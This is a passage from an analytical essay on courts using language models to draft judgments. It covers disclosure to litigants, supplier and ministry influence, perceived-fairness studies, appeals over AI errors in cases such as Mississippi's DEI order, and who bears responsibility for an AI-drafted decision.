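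Finally, the parties need a chance to answer whatever may decide the case. Metikoš and van Domselaar explain that under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a court must disclose all relevant documents it holds. No case law settles whether an AI draft is one of them. A sensible test is whether the draft contains anything new. If it only arranges the parties' evidence and arguments, they have already had a chance to respond. But a model may add a precedent that neither side cited, or a fact that is not in the evidence. In the debt claim, the only evidence shows a payment in 2020, and the court's own software introduced the 2021 date. A judge who found a new date elsewhere would have to put it to the parties before relying on it, and she should do the same when the date comes from a machine.

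She can do this only if she notices that the date is new. A court could rely less on her noticing by sending the parties a tentative ruling, so they can point out errors before it becomes final.

### Independence from suppliers, ministries and senior judges

An independent judge decides without pressure from the government, the parties or other judges. Someone who controls her drafting software could influence her decisions without contacting her, by changing the model, the sources it searches or the instructions sent with every request.

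Suppose a justice ministry runs the software and wants courts to clear debt claims faster. It instructs the software to accept the creditor's sworn declaration as proof of the last payment unless the file contradicts it. Judges remain free to disagree. If the instruction changes the proposed outcome in 3% of 30,000 claims a year, and judges correct a third of those drafts, the ministry's instruction determines the outcome of 600 cases a year. If a legislature passed the same rule of evidence openly, lawyers could read and challenge it, but they can't challenge an instruction they have never seen.

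The danger is greater in tax, benefits and immigration cases, where the government is a party. A ministry that chose the sources could leave out judgments that went against it.

A supplier can unintentionally change the outcomes of cases by replacing one version of a model with another. It may also have its own interest in those outcomes. For example, a company that sold software to both courts and debt buyers would have a customer on one side of thousands of cases.

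Reviewing drafts one at a time does little to protect against this kind of influence. A judge can correct a wrong date, but she can't tell from the case file that the standard of evidence in the drafts has dropped since last month's update.

CEPEJ's guidelines therefore recommend controls on the system itself. Courts should be able to audit the algorithms and training data, and to change supplier without losing functionality. Contracts should forbid suppliers from retraining models on judicial data without express authorisation. Designers should not try to make a system as persuasive as possible. But the guidelines are inconsistent about who should control the system. One passage reserves control of the technology and data to the judiciary, while another accepts infrastructure controlled by "governmental entities", which could include a ministry that appears before the court.

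Some judiciaries decide which AI tools their courts may use. In the Philippines, the full Supreme Court must approve any AI tool before courts use it, according to the Philippine Daily Inquirer. The Court's rules also bind outside suppliers, as Manila Bulletin's *Supreme Court adopts AI governance framework for the Judiciary* (2026) reports. New York limits judges and staff to approved products (The Law Reporters' *New York State Courts Issue AI Use Policy for Judges and Staff* (2025)). South Korea's court administration has instead given judges a guidebook and a checklist of risks for using commercial tools such as ChatGPT and Gemini, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Guidebook for Judges on Safe Use in Trials Released*. A court that relies on a general commercial product has little control over when the supplier changes it.

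Giving a supreme court control of the drafting tool keeps ministries from controlling it, but judges should also be independent of senior judges. Higher courts normally guide lower ones through precedents with published reasons, so a judge can examine a precedent and distinguish it from the case before her. A supreme court that chose the tool's sources and instructions could steer thousands of drafts without deciding a case.

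Whoever is in control, a court could publish the instructions and the list of sources, record every change, and run the same closed cases through the software before and after each update. If 1,000 closed debt cases produced 40 more proposed judgments for companies after an update than before, the court would know to investigate before any judge saw a new draft.

### Arguments about telling the parties

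The main argument for disclosure is that people can't contest what they don't know about. A lawyer who knows that a model drafted a judgment will check its dates against the scans, look up each precedent and search the file for documents that the draft omits. If she doesn't know, she has less reason to suspect that a year was misread.

Equal treatment is also an argument for courts to disclose their use of AI. CEPEJ suggests that procedural rules should require parties to declare their use of generative AI, with sanctions if they don't. A court that enforced such a rule would find it hard to justify hiding its own use of AI.

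Opponents of disclosure point to the confidentiality of deliberations, since judges need to try out ideas in private. A judge might ask a model to draft the ruling both ways to see which holds up better, and releasing both drafts would give the losing party material for an appeal. This is a good reason to keep drafts and instructions private, but a court can reveal that it used a model without releasing either. CEPEJ's guidelines also recommend giving all parties equal access to AI-generated outputs. It is unclear whether that includes a judge's working drafts, but if it does, the recommendation goes too far.

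Although courts don't announce which clerk drafted a judgment, they have more reason to disclose that AI drafted one. Lawyers already know that clerks write drafts and roughly what mistakes to expect from them. A clerk also works for the court, while a model may come from a company the parties have never heard of. This argument will weaken as AI drafting becomes familiar, because people will learn nothing from a notice that says only "AI was used" once they all assume that courts use it.

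The most practical worry is that notices will invite baseless appeals. Suppose a court hears 30,000 debt claims a year and notices lead 1% of defendants to challenge the judgment. If 4% of judgments are seriously wrong, as in the Los Angeles audit, and challengers are no more likely than other defendants to have a good case, only 12 of the 300 challenges will be justified. A vague notice might well have that effect. A notice that states the payment date and the page it came from would let people see whether they have anything to challenge, so a larger share of challenges should be justified. Courts could also require challengers to identify a particular error rather than just object to the use of AI.

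### Disclosure rules

CEPEJ's guidelines require clear documentation of any use of generative AI in judicial decision-making. They also give parties the right to know which parts of a decision it helped produce. This is more demanding than a general notice that AI was used, because in the debt claim it would cover the finding about the last payment. The guidelines also recommend specific procedures for challenging "AI-influenced" decisions, but they don't specify when or how a court should tell the parties about AI use.

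The Philippine Supreme Court adopted a national framework for AI in the judiciary in February 2026. MLex's *Philippine Supreme Court adopts AI governance framework for judiciary* (2026) reports that the framework makes disclosure mandatory. The law firm Cruz Marcelo says the duty applies "in appropriate instances" and that a disclosure must at least name the tool and its version. If the supplier later discovers that a version misreads dates, people can then tell whether their judgment may be affected. But knowing the version doesn't show the man which finding to check. And because the duty applies only in appropriate instances, a party who receives no notice can't tell whether the court used no AI or thought a notice unnecessary.

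Colombia imposes a broader duty. The Constitutional Court of Colombia held in *T-323/24* (2024) that judicial officials who use AI must not let it replace human reasoning and must meet duties of transparency, responsibility and privacy. The Higher Council of the Judiciary, which administers the country's courts, then issued AI guidelines in *Agreement PCSJA24-12243* (2024), which Universidad de los Andes lists as mandatory nationwide.

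Other systems, such as those of Brazil and the US federal courts, let the judge decide whether to mention AI. The California Rules of Court's *Administration of the Judicial Branch* requires state courts to adopt AI policies that cover staff for any purpose but cover judges only for tasks outside their adjudicative role. The court's policy would therefore cover a research attorney who used a model on the debt claim, but it would not have to cover a judge who used the same model to write the judgment.

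The judiciary of England and Wales publishes its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2025) online to promote transparency and open justice. The guidance covers judges, clerks and other support staff. Litigants can read these general rules, but they can't learn from them whether an AI model helped to decide their own case.

### What a useful notice would contain

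A useful notice would identify the part of the decision that the model wrote, the evidence behind the decisive facts, what the judge checked and how to object. In the debt claim, it might read:

> A language model (name and version) drafted this judgment before the judge decided the case. The draft gives 14 March 2021 as the date of your last payment, based on page 12 of the file, which we enclose. The judge checked the date against that page. If you last paid before 2 September 2020, the company sued too late. You can challenge the date by writing to the court within 30 days.

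The man needs no technical knowledge to use this. He can look at the enclosed page, see 2020 and write back. The third sentence also puts pressure on the judge to open the statement, because she can't honestly sign it otherwise, and few judges would want to sign a notice admitting that they had not looked. If she opens the statement, she will probably see the mistake herself.

The same notice would do more good before judgment, when one letter can correct the date, than after the company has started taking money from his wages.

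### How fair assisted decisions seem to the public

Some judges may hesitate to tell the parties that they used AI because they fear losing public trust. Researchers have tested how the use of AI affects perceived fairness, or how fair a procedure seems to people, which can differ from how fair it is. For example, a litigant may feel fairly treated by a judge who never read the file.

People accept and obey decisions more readily when they think the process was fair, even if they lose. Peluso Lopes (2025), in *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI*, traces this finding to laboratory studies by John Thibaut and Laurens Walker, whose participants preferred procedures that gave the parties more control over evidence and arguments. The psychologist Tom Tyler later identified four things people look for: a chance to give their side, an authority that tries to be fair, respectful treatment,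 and neutrality. Peluso Lopes argues that using AI in judicial decisions can damage perceptions of fairness in ways that human judging does not.

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia tested part of this in 2020 with 1,710 people in the United States. Each read a story in which a man named John Smith lost a case about bail, a prison sentence or a refund for a $2,500 camera. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether anyone could follow how the decision-maker had weighed each factor. They described both the human and the algorithm as highly competent. Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

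On average, they rated algorithms 0.47 points lower than humans. In a second experiment in 2021, with 5,086 people and only the bail story, the gap was 0.58 points. A hearing raised ratings by about 0.29 points and an understandable decision by about 0.30, and neither gain differed clearly between humans and algorithms. Together, these gains are as large as the gap, so an algorithm that offers both should seem about as fair as a human who offers neither, but less fair than a human who offers both.

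The type of case affected ratings more than whether a human or an algorithm decided it. In the refund dispute, the closest of the three cases to a debt claim, the average rating was about 3.6 for a human arbitrator and 3.2 for an algorithm. Human judges who passed sentence received an average rating of about 5.0.

These experiments did not test the arrangement that courts use, in which a human reviews a machine's proposal. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) tested it in two further experiments with 7,651 participants, again on sentencing, bail and arbitration. Some participants read about a human judge who reviewed the case thoroughly and others about one who reviewed it briefly, according to NJB's announcement of a seminar on the research, *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*. Even minimal human review of an algorithm's recommendation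 closed the fairness gap, completely among white and conservative participants but only partially among Black liberals.

The study's participants knew that an algorithm had made a recommendation, and most still thought the procedure was as fair as a purely human one. This gives little support to the idea that courts have to hide their use of AI to keep public trust. However, the study used recommendations rather than full drafts, and its participants were judging a stranger's case, so real litigants may react differently.

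The research is much less reassuring about review. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithmic process look legitimate. Three judges received the same draft. Adams only read it, while Baker checked the account statement, yet the public might rate their procedures as equally fair. In the 2022 study, an exploratory analysis linked the gap in perceived fairness between humans and algorithms mainly to beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness. Perhaps people assume that any human who reviews a case does so thoroughly. If so, a notice that says only "a judge reviewed this decision" could reassure people whose files nobody opened. Courts also can't use public approval to tell whether their judges' review is substantive.

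### When nobody is there to object

Every part of procedural fairness is harder to secure in an undefended claim, because the defendant makes no argument for the judge to consider and is not there to correct the draft. Yet CEPEJ includes such claims among those it suggests for pilots.

A defender of the process could say that fairness requires an opportunity to be heard, and the man had one but didn't use it. A claimant should not have to wait forever because a defendant ignores the court. That is a good answer to most complaints about default judgments, if the papers reached the man.

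The man's silence can't count as accepting the misread date. He gave up his chance to answer the company's claim, and the company's own evidence showed that the claim was too late. The court's software introduced the 2021 date after his time to respond had passed, so he never had a chance to answer it.

The judge also has to check that the company has met the legal requirements, even if the defendant stays silent. When a defendant is absent, the court has to supply some of the opposition itself. It could send him the decisive facts before judgment, with a one-line form for disputing them. It could also have a lawyer or a trained law student argue the defendant's side in a random sample of undefended claims, starting from the case file rather than the AI draft.

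A notice would still fail to reach some people. If the company gave the court the wrong address for the man, the notice would go to the same wrong address as the claim he never answered.

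## When an AI-drafted decision is set aside

Someone who loses a case can ask a court to set the decision aside, which would cancel its legal effect. An AI draft can give them up to three grounds. The result may be wrong, as when a court gives judgment on a debt claim that was filed too late. The text may contain something false, such as an invented precedent, even if the result is right. Or the judge may have signed the decision without considering the case, even if the result is right and every sentence is true.

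Courts know how to deal with wrong results. The man in the debt claim has to prove that he last paid in March 2020, and it makes no difference whether a judge, a clerk or a machine misread the year. False content is harder to deal with, because it may not have affected the outcome. If the draft cites an invented case to support the four-year limit, the statute still sets that limit. The hardest thing to prove is that no human decided the case, and most of the law on that question is older than language models.

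### Judgments copied from one side

Judges sometimes sign text that the winning party's lawyers wrote. In *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), Phyllis Anderson claimed that a North Carolina city had refused her a job as recreation director because she was a woman. The trial judge ruled for her in a short memorandum that outlined his reasons. He then asked her lawyer to write detailed findings, let the city respond, and issued findings that differed considerably from the lawyer's draft. An appeal court was especially suspicious of the findings because they had originated with her lawyer, and it reversed the judgment.

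The US Supreme Court restored the trial judge's decision. The justices criticised judges who adopt a party's findings word for word, but held that even those findings are the court's own and that an appeal court may overturn them only if they are clearly wrong. An appeal court must therefore accept a plausible reading of the evidence even if it would have read the evidence differently. The justices also saw no reason to doubt that the findings in this case were the judge's own, since he had set out the framework before the lawyer started writing.

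In *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital* (2013), the Supreme Court of Canada dealt with much heavier copying. The trial judgment, about a child who suffered brain damage at birth, had 368 paragraphs. The judge had written only 47 of them mainly in his own words and had copied the rest from the claimants' submissions. The Court held that copying alone does not rebut the presumption that a judge has done the job properly. The losing side has to show that a reasonable person would conclude that the judge did not consider the issues and decide them independently. This judge had rejected some of the claimants' arguments, which suggested that he had thought about them. The Court did overturn several of his findings of liability, but because of errors in the findings themselves rather than the copying.

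By the same logic, a judge can sign an AI draft without changing a word, and a litigant who proves that a model wrote the text has shown only that the judge copied it. But the facts that reassured these two courts are often missing when a judge uses an AI draft. The judge in Anderson had announced his decision before the draft was written, whereas a model may propose an outcome before the judge has reached one. In the Canadian case, anyone could compare the judgment with the claimants' submissions and see where the judge had departed from them. The parties can't compare a judgment with an AI draft they have never seen.

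The rule that appeal courts accept plausible findings is also poorly suited to AI drafts. Appeal judges defer to a trial judge partly because she has weighed the evidence herself. If she signed an AI draft without opening the file, they would unknowingly be deferring to the model's analysis of the evidence.

Copying from a party can bring AI text into a court that doesn't use AI, and a log of the court's own AI use wouldn't show the problem. In a Georgia murder case, the trial court refused a new trial in a 33-page order after the prosecutor had submitted a 37-page proposed order. On appeal, Chief Justice Nels Peterson said that the trial court's order cited at least five cases that don't exist and at least five more that don't support the point, according to the Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Court Order Apparently Included AI-Hallucinated Cases, Copied from Prosecutor's Proposed Order* (2026).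 When the prosecutor replied that the order had changed since she submitted it, Peterson pointed out that the non-existent cases were in her own initial brief.

### Proving that the judge never considered the case

The leading American cases on who must consider the evidence arose after the Secretary of Agriculture set maximum fees in the 1930s for agents who traded animals at the Kansas City stockyards. The law required a full hearing first. The agents claimed that he had set the fees without hearing or reading the evidence or considering their arguments.

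In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court held that market agents challenging a rate order should have a chance to prove that the official who made it had not considered the evidence. An examiner could take the evidence, and assistants could sift and analyse it, but the official who made the decision had to consider it himself. "The one who decides must hear," the Court wrote. This leaves room for summaries, including AI summaries, but not for signing an order without considering the evidence in any form. It isn't clear how much of the underlying evidence the official has to read.

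The dispute returned to the Supreme Court several times. During the litigation, lawyers questioned the Secretary at length about how he had studied the record and which assistants he had consulted. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Court held that this questioning should never have happened, comparing him to a judge, whom the parties may not question about how she reached her decision. *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) allowed lawyers to question officials who had made formal findings in this way only after a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour.

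Together, these rules make nominal review very hard to challenge:

1. A decision is defective if the adjudicator did not consider the evidence.
2. Courts presume that she did, so the party who objects has to prove otherwise.
3. The party may not question her about it without strong signs of misconduct.
4. The party therefore has to find those signs in the decision, the case file or the court's public records.
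5. A correct draft looks the same in all of them whether the judge tested it or only signed it.

A party can therefore prove nominal review mainly when the draft contains a mistake that no attentive reader would have left in. If a judge reads only the draft decision on a valid debt claim and signs it, as Judge Adams did in the earlier example, the defendant has no evidence that the review was nominal.

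This protection exists for good reasons. If losing parties could question judges about their deliberations, many would, and judges might start to avoid decisions that powerful litigants would make them defend. Public records can sometimes provide evidence without any questioning. If a docket showed that one judge had signed 1,000 default judgments in a working day, a defendant could argue that nobody can check a file in 27 seconds. However, that argument concerns the judge's general practice, not his case in particular. She might have spent ten minutes on his file and almost none on the others.

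After errors appeared in a federal court order in Mississippi in July 2025, Christina Frohock, a law professor at the University of Miami, said that lawyers can't demand an explanation from a judge, although a judge can demand one from them (quoted in Tangermann, *Judge Accused of Using AI to Issue Garbled Ruling*). She thought the public would probably never learn what had happened unless an appeal court insisted, but a senator eventually obtained the explanation.

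### The Mississippi restraining order

In 2025, Mississippi passed House Bill 1193, which restricts diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes in public schools and universities. Teachers, students, parents and organisations sued, arguing that the law violated their right to free speech. On 20 July 2025, Judge Henry Wingate issued a temporary restraining order, a short-term block that lasts until a court can hear fuller argument.

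Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*, lists the errors that the appeal court later found in the order. The order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties, and two officials as defendants in roles in which nobody had sued them. It stated without evidence that three colleges had already cancelled DEI programmes because of the law. It attributed four phrases to the law, including "critical race theory", that do not appear in its text. It cited declarations by four people who do not appear in the record and may not exist. Arrington (2026), in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*, reports that the false plaintiffs included the Mississippi Library Association and a student union.

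Magnolia Tribune's *Judge Wingate admits mistake in use of AI in drafting order* (2025) reports that both sides noticed the errors. The state asked for a correction on 22 July, and the plaintiffs did not oppose this. The next day, the court removed the order from the public docket and replaced it with a corrected version dated 20 July. When the state asked the court to restore the original to the record, the court refused and called the errors "clerical". In August, Wingate issued a preliminary injunction blocking parts of the law while the case continued. The injunction incorporated the corrected order by reference.

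Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Wingate in October 2025 to ask whether AI had played a part. Wingate (2025) replied in a letter to the head of the federal courts' administrative office. He wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI tool that answers questions with the help of web searches, to compile public information from the docket. The resulting early draft was docketed before it went through his chambers' usual checks. He attributed the errors to "a lapse in human oversight". He said he had removed the order so that nobody would cite it in future cases, and that the clerk's office would keep a copy. He used "clerical" to mean that his chambers had failed to confirm certain information, but that the core legal reasoning and the result were sound.

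This explains how an unchecked draft reached the docket, but not why the corrected order cited a 1974 appeal decision, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, that does not exist. Either the corrected order also missed the usual checks, or the checks failed to catch an invented case. The news site Mississippi Today had questioned the citation in July 2025, before Wingate incorporated the order into his injunction. Wingate did not mention it in his letter, although he wrote that he was responsible for the accuracy of every case he cited. The citation was still in the order when the appeal judges raised it at a hearing on 31 August 2026.

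The letter also leaves out whether Wingate had read the first draft before it became an order of his court, and the parties could not ask him. Either he read it and failed to notice parties who were not in his case, or an order took effect that no judge had considered.

### The injunction and the change of judge

Mississippi appealed the injunction to the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit. Before the hearing, the three judges told the lawyers to be ready to discuss whether a different judge should take over the case, "especially in light of the use of AI" (MyJoyOnline). The state wanted a new judge partly because of the AI use (Vance and Bose, 2026, *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban*). At the hearing, Judge Jerry Smith asked whether the court could be confident that the invented names and statements "didn't infect [the trial judge's] ultimate reasoning" (Legaltech Monitor,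 2026).

On 22 October 2026, in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, the court set the injunction aside and sent the case back for a different judge to hear. News coverage focused on the AI errors, but the court also found serious legal mistakes that would have been wrong no matter who wrote them.

The most important finding concerned the test from *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about social media laws. A party who challenges a whole law on free speech grounds must first establish everything the law covers, then show that its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. *Appeals Court Allows Mississippi Ban On DEI, Removes Judge Over AI Use* (Stieber, 2026) gives extracts in which Smith wrote that Wingate had treated the test as met because the plaintiffs named books and programmes they thought were at risk. Smith also wrote that Wingate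 had accepted their claims while barely considering the state's arguments, and had ignored the possibility that parts of the law only prohibited discrimination that was already illegal. PJ Media's *October’s Dishonorable Judicial Conduct Award Goes to a DEI Judge* (2026), a partisan column, quotes a further finding that Wingate had the law on injunctions "completely backwards".

The AI errors mattered most to the choice of judge. The Fifth Circuit rarely moves a case to another judge, and has two tests for doing so. National Law Review's *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL* (2026) reproduces the court's reasoning on the first, which has three factors:

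- **Whether the judge could set aside his earlier views.** Wingate had deleted the invented facts without explaining why the order should stand without them. Smith thought that an embarrassed judge would be tempted to prove that his first view had been right all along.
- **How the case would look to the public.** Returning it to the same judge, to decide on entirely different facts and law, would lower public respect for the courts.
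- **Whether the benefit was worth the duplicated work.** The new judge would have the appeal court's guidance on the law, and the effort spent on the earlier proceedings was already lost.

The second test is how the proceedings would appear to an objective observer. The court found that such an observer might question the proceedings' impartiality (quoted in Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage*, 2026).

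Wingate said in his defence that the invented material had not affected his reasoning. But if the false declarations had supported the order, deleting them removed that support, and if they had not, he needed to explain why they were there and what justified the order instead. Smith criticised him for explaining neither. A judge who had tested the first draft could have pointed to the real evidence.

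The decision is weaker authority for setting aside orders with false content than it may seem. The invented parties, quotations and declarations were in the first restraining order, which the court had replaced before it issued the injunction under appeal. The only known invention in the injunction itself was the *Cousins* citation, which came from the corrected order. The Fifth Circuit therefore didn't have to decide whether false content would invalidate an otherwise legally sound injunction.

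It also did not decide whether a human had made the decision. Smith accused Wingate of careless work, but also suggested that he, or "perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had manipulated the law to serve a policy agenda. These accusations imply different answers, because a judge who bends the law to reach a result has still decided the case, but one who signs an AI-drafted argument without testing it may not have. Which accusation was true made no difference to the appeal, since Wingate was responsible for the reasons either way.

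Judge Kurt Engelhardt joined Smith's opinion. The third judge, Catharina Haynes, agreed only with its final paragraph, which set the injunction aside and ordered the change of judge. The judges did not rule on whether the law is constitutional, and they did not sanction Wingate. The Los Angeles Times' *Federal appeals court clears way for Mississippi schools to enforce DEI ban* reported that the plaintiffs had several weeks to request a rehearing before the law could take effect.

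The parties also had advantages that most litigants lack. Lawyers on both sides knew who had sued whom, and a state attorney general's office had the resources to pursue the matter. The state had also attached the original order to a later motion, and the appeal judges said in a footnote that they were "lucky" it had, because Wingate had removed the order from public view.

### Other decisions with AI errors

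Judges can sometimes correct a faulty decision without an appeal. In June 2025, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey refused to dismiss a lawsuit by investors in CorMedix, a drug company. A defence lawyer wrote to him that the opinion misstated the outcomes of cases and included quotations that did not appear in the cases cited. Neals withdrew the opinion in July. He later explained that an intern had used ChatGPT for research. He and Wingate both told Grassley that the faulty decisions had bypassed their normal review. Withdrawal is quick and cheap, but it depends on a party checking the citations and a judge willing to admit the mistake.

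Dechert reports that an Oklahoma state judge told an investigator he had used ChatGPT for research himself, and that an order he drafted cited two cases that don't exist. Because the judge wrote the order, it would be hard to argue that no human decided the case, but he hadn't checked his sources.

Two Latin American courts have dealt more directly with whether a judge had handed the decision to AI. In 2023, a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, had to decide whether a health insurer should exempt an autistic child from fees. He ruled for the child and included in his judgment ChatGPT's answers to his questions about the case. The Constitutional Court of Colombia reviewed the judgment in T-323 of 2024 and found no violation of due process, because the judge had reached and justified his decision before he used the tool.

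In October 2025, an appeal court in the Argentine province of Chubut annulled a robbery conviction because the trial judge had left in the judgment a chatbot's remark that a section was "ready to copy and paste". The appeal court held that it could not trace the judge's own reasoning and that he could not delegate the decision. It ordered a new trial before a different judge.

Both judgments contained text from a chatbot. Readers of the Colombian judgment could see which words came from ChatGPT and check whether the judge's other reasons were enough without them. Readers of the Chubut judgment could see that a chatbot had written something, but not how much. The Colombian court's approach still has a weakness, because another judge could adopt a chatbot's answer and then write a judgment that puts his own reasons first.

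The Argentine decision is the clearest example of a court setting a judgment aside because a human may not have decided it. The remark did not show that the defendant was innocent or that any finding was false. One objection to setting the judgment aside is that a new trial takes time and money and may end in the same conviction. The same objection would apply to the debt claim that Judge Adams signed without opening the file, because the claim was valid and a second judge would also find for the company.

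Courts already set decisions aside without proof that the result was wrong. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the US Supreme Court reversed a conviction, regardless of the evidence against the defendant, because the mayor who tried the case received money only if he convicted. If a person is entitled to an impartial judge even when the evidence is overwhelming, he should presumably also be entitled to a judge who considers the evidence. The second right is harder to enforce in practice, because a court can use records to establish that the mayor was paid, but there would have been no record of whether he considered the evidence.

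### Which defects a reader can find

If the judge in Chubut had deleted one sentence, the appeal court might never have questioned his reasoning, even though the rest of it would have been the same. What a party can challenge depends heavily on how hard the defect is to find. The table lists defects from easiest to hardest to find.

| Defect | Example | What someone has to do to find it |
|---|---|---|
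| A chatbot's remark left in the text | Chubut | Read the decision |
| People who are not parties to the case | Mississippi | Compare the names with the complaint |
| Words that are not in a statute | Mississippi | Search the statute |
| A precedent that does not exist | Mississippi, Georgia, Oklahoma | Search a legal database |
| A real precedent with a false quotation or outcome | New Jersey | Open the cited case and read it |
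| A misread date | The invented debt claim | Compare the decision with the scanned page |
| A document that the draft leaves out | The man's letter to the court | Read the whole file |
| A correct draft that the judge never tested | Judge Adams | Find evidence outside the decision and the file |

All the real cases are in the upper rows. Defects in the lower rows are less likely to become public, so these cases don't show that invented citations are the most common problem with AI drafts. Suppose judges sign 1,000 AI drafts without testing them. Of these, 50 cite an invented case, another 50 misread a date or leave out a document, and 900 are correct. If the parties discover 40 of the invented citations and five of the other errors, 89% of the known incidents will involve citations, even though the two kinds of error are equally common. The public will also learn of only 45 of the 1,000 nominal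 reviews.

Now suppose the supplier adds a program that removes every citation it can't find in a legal database. The 50 misread dates and omissions remain, and the judges still haven't tested any of the drafts, but known incidents fall from 45 to five and the court appears to have solved the problem. An invented citation does little harm when the law is clear, but it can show that nobody checked the text. As drafting tools improve, parties will lose the kind of evidence that exposed most of the real cases here.

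The lack of visible evidence can also harm judges who have done nothing wrong. In a footnote to an election case in February 2026, Judge Edith Jones of the Fifth Circuit questioned whether Xavier Rodriguez, the Texas judge who has written about his tests of AI tools, had used AI improperly to reach his decision. Zeller argues in *5th Circuit Footnote Insinuates Dist. Court Judge Rodriguez Improperly Used AI* that the article Jones cited did not support the suggestion, though he works for a technology vendor, which may influence his view. Neither a party nor the judge can prove from a fluent judgment whether the judge relied on a machine.

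Records could help both of them without anyone having to question a judge about her thinking. If a party gave a specific reason for doubt, the appeal court could ask the trial court for a log showing whether an AI draft came before the decision, and for any note the judge made of the decisive facts before opening the draft. If a draft had proposed the outcome and the trial judge had made no such note, the appeal judges could examine the facts afresh instead of deferring to her findings.

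This would be unfair to a judge who checked everything but wrote nothing down, although her judgment would stand if the facts were right. It would also work better in cases that depend entirely on documents, such as some debt claims, where an appeal judge can open the same account statement and see the year. Where the outcome depends on whether a witness was telling the truth, the appeal court would have to order a new hearing.

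## Who answers for a decision drafted by AI

When an appeal court sets aside an AI-drafted judgment, it corrects the result but doesn't settle who should answer for the mistake. "Answering for" a decision can mean at least five things. Suppose the man in the debt claim has proved that he last paid in March 2020, and the court has cancelled the $4,800 judgment.

1. Who wrote the text? A language model did, working from a year that the recognition software had misread and from instructions that court staff or the supplier had written.
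2. Who had authority to decide? Only the judge did, because the draft had no legal force until she signed it.
3. Who must justify the decision? The judge owes the parties reasons for the judgment. She probably can't explain why the court bought software that misreads faded scans, so the administrators who bought it owe that explanation.
4. Who deserves blame? That depends on what each person knew and could have done. It may be the judge if she had half an hour and never opened the account statement, or the supplier if it knew about the fault and kept quiet.
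5. Who pays? The man has already paid, because the company took money from his wages. The company normally has to return it once the judgment is gone, but he may get nothing for the rent he missed in the meantime.

Responsibility was also split in a Georgia murder case in which a trial judge adopted invented citations from a prosecutor's proposed order. The prosecutor, Deborah Leslie, had used AI for the citations, but only the judge could deny the defendant, Hannah Payne, a new trial. *AI errors in murder case lead to discipline for Georgia prosecutor* (2026) reports that the state's Supreme Court cancelled the ruling in May 2026 and sent the case back to the judge. According to Dawn's *Prosecutor reprimanded after AI errors in murder case* (2026), the justices barred Leslie from appearing before them for six months and ordered her to take further training. They also urged trial judges to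 keep in mind, when reviewing proposed orders, that AI might have been used. Payne, who is serving life plus 13 years and wrote none of the order, had to wait for another ruling.

### Why the signing judge is responsible

Most rules start from the principle that whoever signs a decision is responsible for it. CEPEJ gives judges "ultimate and exclusive responsibility" for their decisions, whatever technology they used. Williams reports that an advisory committee of the New York court system says judges may delegate drafting to AI, but not judgment.

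One reason for the rule is that it spares the losing party an investigation. The Oregon Court of Appeals applied a similar rule when it fined a lawyer, Bill Ghiorso, $10,000 for a brief containing at least 15 invented citations and nine invented quotations. He said his law clerk had been using a search engine. Law & Crime's *Court gives attorney record fine for error-filled brief 'fabricated' by AI* quotes the court as answering that whoever signs a brief certifies its citations, whether a colleague or a computer produced the first draft. Similarly, the man in the debt claim can challenge the judgment without finding out who or what wrote each sentence.

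The rule also puts the duty on the person who can always stop a wrong draft. If the judge could pass responsibility to the supplier, she would have less reason to open the account statement. And a supplier that had to answer for the content of judgments would want a say in them, which would threaten her independence.

However, a signature doesn't show how much blame the signer deserves. In *Withers v. Aberdeen*, a 2026 Mississippi case that Lat (2026) describes in *Judicial Notice (06.14.26)*, lawyers on both sides filed papers citing fake cases. The federal judge fined the two lawyers who had prepared the papers $2,500 and $3,500 and barred both from the district for two years. She fined two local lawyers who had signed the papers without reviewing them $1,000 each. In Delaware, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a magistrate judge found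 that three lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only two, because the third had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors anyway.

All of these lawyers had to answer for what they signed, but the judges adjusted each penalty to the lawyer's part in it. The same distinction makes sense for a judge who signs an AI draft. CEPEJ's word "exclusive" rightly applies to the judge's authority, but it shouldn't apply to blame if a supplier had hidden a fault. It can't apply to compensation either, because CEPEJ wants the state to compensate people for the harm.

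### Matthias's responsibility gap

The signature rule is fair only if the signer had enough control over the outcome. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that with learning machines there may be nobody who did. His argument runs as follows:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if she knew the relevant facts and could freely have chosen to act differently.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody usually meets this condition. The operator does if the machine behaves as the manual describes, and the manufacturer does if it doesn't.
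3. A machine that learns while in use changes its own behaviour, so neither of them can predict or control what it will do in a particular situation.
4. Some harms therefore have no one whom society can justly hold responsible.

In one of his examples, a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so he misses a meeting at considerable cost. The manufacturer could not have foreseen this, because the lift had adjusted its own program since leaving the factory.

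AI drafting only partly fits this description. A language model usually stays fixed between updates and doesn't learn from each decision it drafts. But its developers can't foresee every output, because it stores what it has learned as numbers that nobody can read like a list of rules. Matthias makes the same point about neural networks generally. Suppose that nobody could have predicted how the software would read the year on this scan.

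Although the judge didn't control the software, she could still have prevented the harm without predicting its behaviour. She only had to open the account statement before signing the judgment.

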